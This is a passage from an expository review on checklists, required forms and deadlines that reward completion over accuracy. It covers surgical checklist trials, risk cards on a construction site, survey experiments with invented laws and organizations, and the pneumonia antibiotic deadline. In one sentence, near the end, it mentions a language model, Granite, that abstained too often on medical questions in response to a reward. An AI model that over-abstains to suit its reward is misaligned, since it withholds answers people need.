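| List not completed | 4,500 | 900 | 63 | 1.17% |

Patients with a completed list die less than half as often, only because fewer of them were emergencies.

Researchers can reduce the problem by comparing patients with similar records. At a teaching hospital in Chile, *World Health Organization (WHO) surgical safety checklist implementation* matched 29,250 patients who had a checklist with similar patients who did not. In-hospital deaths were 0.61% with the checklist and 0.79% without it, an odds ratio of 0.73 (0.61 to 0.89). Matching accounts only for what the hospital recorded, so signs of illness that no code captures can still bias the result. However, the Chilean and Ontario intervals overlap, and a reduction in deaths of 11% to 20% would fit both.

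### Trials that assigned the checklist

A stepped-wedge trial addresses this problem by randomizing when each department adopts the checklist. All departments start without it, and during the rollout some use it while others are still waiting. Arvid Haugen and colleagues published one such trial in 2015, covering 4,475 operations in five surgical specialties at two Norwegian hospitals. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%. Deaths fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, but that difference was not statistically significant.

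*Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved* (2016), a systematic review of 25 studies, points out that the trial excluded operations in which teams did not comply with the checklist, which were 25.6% of those that should have had it. This reintroduces confounding, because a team's reasons for skipping the checklist may include the patient's condition. The groups also differed in their mix of specialties, and the checklist group had more emergency surgery, which would tend to hide a benefit. The trial is still better evidence than a simple before-and-after study, but it does not cleanly compare hospitals told to use the checklist with hospitals that were not.

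The same review describes a trial in India that randomly assigned 700 individual patients to surgery with or without the checklist. Deaths, bleeding and wound complications fell with the checklist, but the total complication rate did not. The surgical teams knew which patients were assigned to the checklist, and habits learned with one group could have carried over to the other.

Larger programs give further reason for caution. *Surgical Safety Checklists in Children's Surgery* notes that Keystone Surgery, a checklist-based program in Michigan, did not reduce complications or 30-day mortality. *Modifiable Perioperative Practices for the Prevention of Postoperative Complications After Cardiac Surgery* (2026) is more favorable and links checklists to fewer complications and deaths across many kinds of surgery, but it is a narrative review without a systematic method for finding and weighing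 conflicting studies.

### Better practice, same number of deaths

In Ontario, nobody measured what the teams did. Two large randomized trials outside surgery measured both what staff did and the outcomes, so their results can be used to distinguish a checklist staff did not follow from one they followed without effect.

The BetterBirth trial, which Katherine Semrau and colleagues published in 2017, took place at 120 birth facilities in the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh. At half of them, coaches spent eight months helping birth attendants use a WHO checklist for childbirth. Observers watched births at 30 of the facilities and counted how many of 18 essential practices the attendants carried out. After two months, attendants carried out 73% of the practices at facilities with coaching and 42% at those without. After a year, when the coaching had ended, the rates were 62% and 44%.

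Coaching improved practices but not outcomes. Within a week of birth, the baby or mother had died, or the mother had had a severe complication, in 15.1% of births with coaching and 15.3% without, a risk ratio of 0.99 (0.83 to 1.18). With more than 157,000 births in the trial, a large benefit is unlikely. False ticks cannot explain this result, because observers saw the practices improve. The trial looks more like means–ends decoupling, although attendants still left out more than a quarter of the practices, and some emergencies need skills, drugs or a referral hospital that a checklist cannot supply.

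The Brazilian trial covered 118 intensive care units. *A cluster randomized trial of a multifaceted quality improvement intervention*, its protocol, describes a package of checklists, daily goals agreed on ward rounds, and prompts to clinicians. According to the results, published in 2016, staff in units with the package used gentler ventilator settings and less heavy sedation, and they rated teamwork more highly. In-hospital mortality was 32.9% with the package and 34.8% without. After adjustment the odds ratio was 1.02 (confidence interval 0.82 to 1.26), so the small difference in mortality probably reflects differences between the patients in the two groups. The trial does not rule out a worthwhile benefit or some harm.

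Neither trial provides much direct evidence about surgery. A sponge count prevents a specific accident, whereas most patients who die in intensive care die of the illness that brought them there. But both trials are evidence against the assumption, common in the Ontario dispute, that outcomes will improve once staff actually carry out the checks.

### Errors planted in the Time Out

Even a check that everyone performs correctly may fail to catch a mistake. Muensterer, Kreutz and colleagues (2020), in *The timeout procedure in pediatric surgery*, tested this at a German children's surgery department by having surgeons get things wrong on purpose. It worked like this:

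1. A random list selected 120 of 1,800 operations over 16 months and the type of error for each.
2. During the Time Out, the surgeon read out one false item, such as the wrong side or "no allergies" for a child allergic to amoxicillin. The rest of the team did not know about the study.
3. A senior medical student or another observer noted whether anybody objected, and who.
4. If nobody had spoken by the end of the doctors' part of the check, the surgeon corrected the error before going on.

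The team covered every item in all 120 cases, so it would have scored perfectly in an audit or with an observer using a tick sheet. But it caught only 54% of the errors, when the researchers had expected about 95%.

| False item | Cases | Caught | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 30 | 77% | 58–90% |
| Name | 15 | 67% | 38–88% |
| Site or side | 15 | 60% | 32–84% |
| Allergy | 14 | 50% | 23–77% |
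| Operation | 16 | 44% | 20–70% |
| Age | 30 | 30% | 15–49% |
| All | 120 | 54% | 45–63% |

Leaving out age and gender hardly changes the result, since the team caught 33 of the 60 remaining errors, or 55%. This matters because a wrong age may be harmless, and a listener could easily take it for a slip of the tongue. The numbers for single items are too small to rank the items.

Anaesthetists made 64% of the catches, nurses 28%, trainee surgeons 6% and medical students 1%. Anaesthetists read out their own part of this hospital's Time Out, which may keep them attentive, and they do not work under the surgeon. The study can't separate people who failed to notice from people who noticed and kept quiet, because nobody asked them afterwards. The early correction also took away the nurses' last chance to object. For both reasons, the true rate of noticing could be higher than 54%.

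The experiment tests only whether listeners catch a false statement by the person leading the check. In a real mix-up, reading the consent form aloud might itself make the surgeon stop. And a check that catches half of the errors that everyone else missed is still useful. But the study does show that, in this department at least, a completed Time Out is not proof that the details were right.

### A better moment for the Sign Out

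If attention is the weak point, changing when and how a team does the check may help more than insisting on completion. Tully, Ng and colleagues tried this with the sign-out, the phase teams most often neglect, in *Improving the WHO Surgical Safety Checklist sign-out*. They watched seven vascular operations and rated how busy each person was around three events at the end. The whole team was free for 10 of the 28 minutes observed around final wound closure, but for only 3 around the nurses' count and 2 around the patient's transfer to a trolley. They therefore started the new sign-out once the wound was closed. A nurse addressed the surgeon directly, and the surgeon had to repeat the information back.

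The researchers compared the vascular department with an orthopaedic department that kept the standard Sign Out:

| | Vascular, before | Vascular, after | Orthopaedic, before | Orthopaedic, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign Out fully completed | 68% | 85% | 63% | 73% |
| Team took an active part | 62% | 91% | 70% | 46% |

In the orthopaedic department, completion rose while participation fell, so an audit of completed checklists would have shown an improvement while the team was paying less attention. The fall in participation is unlikely to be due to chance, but the rise in completion may well be. The paper reports a significant result, but that test also covered partial and missing Sign Outs, and missing ones rose from 4% to 12%.

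The vascular results are encouraging, but the study covered only 185 operations, did not assign the departments at random, lost some of its observers and did not measure patient outcomes.

### Risk cards on a construction site

Many companies ask workers to fill in a short card before each task, with yes-or-no questions about safety and space to list hazards. The card is often called a "Take 5". Havinga and colleagues (2022), in *Should We Cut the Cards?*, studied the cards on an Australian construction site with about 80 workers. After three months of ordinary use, managers required three cards a day from each worker for two weeks, then made the cards optional, banned them, and made them optional again.

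The rules had a large effect on how many cards workers handed in. They submitted about 100 a month at first and 101 a day when managers required them. The number fell to about 9 a day once the cards were optional and to none on record during the ban, then rose to 11 a day after it ended.

A researcher on site recorded signs of care, such as testing equipment, acting as a lookout for a colleague or going back for forgotten gear, and found no difference between the phases. The researcher also never saw a worker change plans because of a card. Most workers filled in their cards before they reached the site, sometimes a whole booklet at once, and some filled in cards for the entire crew. The hazards on a card often did not match the job. Workers commonly said the cards were useful, but for other people or other tasks.

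This is good evidence that these cards did little for these workers, but the study did not measure accidents, so the cards could still have affected them. The scale for signs of care was coarse. Anything seen more than 50 times in a phase got the top rating, so a rise from 60 to 100 would not have shown up. The researcher also knew which rules were in force.

The experiment comes close to separating incentives from legitimacy, because managers removed the pressure to fill in cards but left the work unchanged. The number of cards fell by about 90%, as the multitask model predicts when workers gain nothing else from an activity. But one crew still filled in cards during the ban before a risky job that was new to them, in case something went wrong and someone blamed them. After heavy pipes fell from a crane, also during the ban, site managers told that crew to fill in a card for the same reason.

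## Human studies of forms with no room for doubt

Workers who fill in a risk card before they reach the site are answering before they know the answers. Survey researchers have measured how often people do this by asking for opinions about things that do not exist. The only accurate response is "I don't know", so the researchers can count every other response as an error. Respondents earn nothing for having an opinion, but they feel pressure to give one from the form of the question and from the wish to be polite, look informed or finish quickly.

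### Opinions on a law that did not exist

In 1980, George Bishop and colleagues at the University of Cincinnati reported that they had asked people in the area whether the Public Affairs Act should be repealed. There was no such act, but 33% took a side. When the interviewer first gave people a chance to say they had no opinion, only about one in ten took a side.

Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser published a similar experiment the same year, using two real but very obscure pieces of legislation. Smith gives the wording of one question in *Educated Don't Knows*. The interviewer said that Congress had been considering the Agricultural Trade Act of 1978 and asked whether the person favored or opposed it, "or do you not have an opinion on that issue?" Kalton and Schuman (1982) report in *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses* that 30% of people gave an opinion on the two laws when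 the question left out the no-opinion option, and 10% or fewer did when it was included.

The wording also changed who answered. On ordinary survey questions, people who did not finish high school typically give no answer two to three times as often as people with a college education. But Smith found that less educated people were more likely to offer an opinion on the obscure and invented laws. He suggests that they may have felt more pressure to hide what they thought was ignorance. When the question mentioned having no opinion, the difference between the groups shrank to less than 2 percentage points.

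Sturgis and Smith (2010), in *Fictitious Issues Revisited*, repeated the experiment in Britain, where interviewers asked people at home about an invented Monetary Control Bill or Agricultural Trade Bill. Only 15% supported or opposed the first and 11% the second. But between a fifth and a quarter chose the middle option on the answer card, "neither support nor oppose". If those answers count as opinions too, the total is about 35%, close to the American figure. People can choose a middle option to avoid both taking a side and admitting that they have never heard of the bill, so the rate of false opinions depends on whether researchers count that option as an opinion.

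In the British study, people who said they were interested in politics were more likely to offer an opinion. For the Agricultural Trade Bill, this link was stronger when the interviewer had just asked about their interest, perhaps because they felt they ought to have a view. People who knew more about politics were less likely to offer an opinion, though this was clear for only one of the bills. The polling company YouGov later revived the Public Affairs Act for a British survey, and 18% of respondents had an opinion on it, Jonathan Jones reported in the *Spectator*.

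### Six invented organizations

Andersen, Mayerl and colleagues (2023), in *Pseudo-Opinions in Online Surveys*, removed the interviewer altogether. In August 2019, they asked 1,288 adults in Germany to rate 14 organizations online as mostly positive or mostly negative. Six of the organizations were invented. A random half of the participants saw a "don't know" option. The others could move on without answering, but nobody pointed this out. The table gives the share who rated each invented organization:

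| Organization | "Don't know" not shown | "Don't know" shown |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental Court | 86% | 63% |
| Coastal Aid Agency | 78% | 41% |
| German Nuclear Forum | 66% | 24% |
| Prague Energy Transition Initiative | 65% | 22% |
| World Space Agency | 59% | 21% |
| Herbert Schmaar Foundation | 40% | 7% |

On average, the option lowered the share from 66% to 30%, which is close to the effect of an "Unknown" option on language models answering true-or-false questions.

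Even when offered a "don't know" option, most people rated the Environmental Court. Its name suggests what such a court would do, and some people may have thought they had heard of it. The option helps people who realize that they don't know, but it does little for those who mistakenly think they do. Few people rated the Herbert Schmaar Foundation, whose name suggests nothing, when they were offered the option.

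### Quick guesses or careful ones

There are two main accounts of how people answer such questions. The political scientist Philip Converse thought they more or less flip a mental coin. Schuman and Presser thought people make an educated guess about what the law is for and then answer sincerely about that. They pointed out that nearly two thirds of the opinions on the Agricultural Trade Act were in favor, whereas coin flips would split evenly. In recorded interviews, many people also wondered aloud what the act might be.

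Andersen and colleagues timed the answers, which took about three seconds on average, to test whether people were working out a meaning. If they were, those who gave opinions should have taken longer, but they were faster. People who averaged a second longer per answer were 3 to 4 percentage points less likely to rate an invented organization. The same person was also slightly less likely to rate one when answering more slowly than usual. This held whether or not the screen offered "don't know", so the delay was not just people looking for a way to skip the question. However, the relationship with average speed did not follow a straight line, and the chance of an opinion seemed to rise again among the slowest people.

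The names mattered too, since more than twice as many people rated the Environmental Court as rated the Herbert Schmaar Foundation when "don't know" was missing. Andersen and colleagues conclude that people answer from the first association a name suggests, without much thought. An interviewer in the room may make people try harder, so Schuman and Presser could still be right about their own respondents. In the online survey, people felt pressure to answer partly because a quick guess got them to the next screen sooner.

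A required field in an electronic medical record creates a similar problem if the software will not continue until someone enters a value. It is harder to measure how often people then make one up, because every patient has a real blood pressure and a guess of 120 over 80 looks just like a measurement. To detect guesses, researchers need an independent record, such as the audio recordings that Berdahl and colleagues compared with doctors' notes. But payment rules also rewarded those doctors for fuller notes, so researchers can't tell from their false entries what a required field does by itself.

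### Permission to skip

Most surveys ask about real issues, on which only some people have opinions. Elkjær and Wlezien (2024), in *Estimating public opinion from surveys*, asked 4,810 Americans whether they supported or opposed eight policies, including a minimum wage increase and the repeal of the estate tax. Before the survey began, the researchers told all participants they could skip any question. Half also saw a "don't know" option beside each policy.

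Without the option to give no opinion, participants skipped 10 of 19,240 questions. With it, they gave no opinion on 2,868, or 15%. Giving them permission once at the start made almost no difference. In the German survey, the share of people who skipped an invented organization ranged from 15% to 61% across the organizations, even though they hadn't been told they could skip. Americans may have found it easier to come up with an opinion on a real policy, but the two groups also came from different online panels.

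When the survey offered "don't know", 38.5% of people chose it on the estate tax and 20% on capital gains tax, compared with roughly 6% to 13% on the other policies. Later in the survey, the researchers repeated three of the questions, removing the option for people who had been given it the first time and adding it for those who hadn't. One participant who had chosen "don't know" on the estate tax told the researchers in a message that the second answer, given without that option, should count as "forced and therefore invalid".

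In these surveys, the form alone changes people's answers. Instructions alone can do the same to a model if they require a boxed answer and never mention "I don't know". The surveys are therefore better evidence about the effect of a task's wording than about the effect of a format reward.

### When "don't know" is too easy

If a survey always offers "don't know" as an answer, people may choose it to avoid thinking. Jon Krosnick and colleagues argued this in 2002 from experiments in face-to-face and telephone surveys from around 1990. More people chose the option late in an interview, when they were probably tired, and leaving it out did not make the remaining answers worse. The researchers concluded that surveys offering the option miss opinions that people could have given with a little effort. Many survey organizations now leave it out for this reason.

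Elkjær and Wlezien looked for evidence of whether offering "don't know" loses real opinions or prevents random guesses. If the option mostly attracts people who have opinions but don't make the effort to give them, removing it should leave the balance between support and opposition about the same. If it mostly attracts people with no opinion, removing it should add random guesses and pull the result toward 50–50. Across the eight policies, the option shifted the balance by an average of only 1 percentage point, which could be due to chance. The largest shift was 3 points, on vaccine mandates.

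This is weaker evidence for Krosnick's view than it seems. Suppose 60% of people with an opinion support a policy, and a tenth of all respondents have no opinion and answer at random. Measured support then falls only to 59%, a change too small for most surveys to detect.

The effect should be larger among people who know little about politics, and on some policies it was. Among participants who got at most one of five factual questions right, opinion on keeping the estate tax was split almost evenly without a "don't know" option. With the option, only 39% of those who gave an opinion wanted to keep the tax. Random guessing may not explain the whole difference, because if half of this group had no opinion and guessed at random, support would be about 45%, not close to 50%. Some of the guessers may have leaned toward keeping the tax. On three of the eight policies, this group's answers did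 not shift in the expected direction.

People who could choose "don't know" but still gave an opinion were also surer of their answers, especially on the estate tax, as one would expect if the least certain people had chosen "don't know". The results suggest that the option filters out guesses on unfamiliar subjects but loses some real opinions on familiar ones. Granite also abstained too often on the medical questions, but it was responding to a reward, while a survey respondent who chooses "don't know" mainly saves effort.

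### Antibiotics within four hours

A deadline can also force an answer. In the early 2000s, Medicare, the American government's health insurance program for older people, and the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, began to measure how soon patients with pneumonia received antibiotics. The limit was first eight hours after arrival, then four. Studies of Medicare patients had linked early treatment to fewer deaths. Hospitals' results became public, and Medicare paid less to hospitals that did not report them. Because payment depended mainly on reporting, the pressure on most hospitals to meet the target came from the deadline and their concern for their reputation.

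Pneumonia can be hard to tell from heart failure or a flare-up of chronic lung disease, and the first X-ray may not settle it. Watts and Bryan (2012) note in *Emergency Department Pneumonia Patients Who do not Meet the Six-Hour Criteria* that earlier research had traced late antibiotics partly to crowded emergency departments and partly to patients with unusual symptoms. The patients most likely to get antibiotics after the deadline therefore included those whose diagnosis was least clear.

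The score gave doctors a reason to treat such patients before they were sure, because it covered only patients who turned out to have pneumonia. Suppose 100 people arrive with a cough and a fever, 40 of them have pneumonia, and after four hours the doctors are sure about 25 of those 40. If they treat only the 25, the hospital meets the target for 63% of its pneumonia patients. If they treat all 100, it meets the target for 100%, and the 60 people who received antibiotics unnecessarily do not appear in the score. Guessing can therefore raise the score but never lower it, much as the multitask model predicts when an employer measures speed but not accuracy.

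Two studies compared diagnoses before and after the limit became stricter. Kanwar and colleagues (2007) reviewed the records of patients whom one hospital had admitted with a diagnosis of pneumonia:

| Patients admitted with a diagnosis of pneumonia | 2003 | 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Received antibiotics within four hours | 54% | 66% |
| Had no abnormality on the chest X-ray | 21% | 29% |
| Still had pneumonia as the final diagnosis | 76% | 59% |

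The hospital got faster, but the share of these patients who turned out not to have pneumonia rose from about a quarter to about two fifths.

Welker and colleagues (2008) compared patients at another hospital under the eight-hour and four-hour limits. Under the shorter limit, the odds that a patient admitted with a diagnosis of pneumonia met a fixed set of criteria for the disease were 39% lower. By discharge, the emergency doctor's diagnosis agreed with the criteria in 54% of cases, compared with 62% under the longer limit, though this difference could be due to chance. Diagnosis at this hospital seems to have become less accurate, while the average time to the first dose hardly changed.

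Both studies covered a single hospital and had no comparison group, so something else may have changed over the same period. They also examined only patients already diagnosed with pneumonia, so they can show that false alarms became more common, but not whether the rule led doctors to recognize some real cases earlier.

A mistaken diagnosis can persist after a patient leaves the emergency department. *Inappropriate Diagnosis of Pneumonia Among Hospitalized Adults* (2024) covers 2,079 patients whose pneumonia diagnosis was not justified. Of these, 88% still received a full course of antibiotics, and the median treatment lasted seven days. The study does not concern the four-hour rule, but it weakens the argument that doctors can diagnose early to meet a deadline and correct mistakes later with little harm.

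After criticism of the four-hour limit, the measure's sponsors extended it to six hours in 2007. They also let hospitals exclude patients whose doctors had recorded that the diagnosis was uncertain, which gave the form something like a "don't know" option. The six-hour standard was still in use when Watts and Bryan did their study, and Medicare has since dropped the measure.
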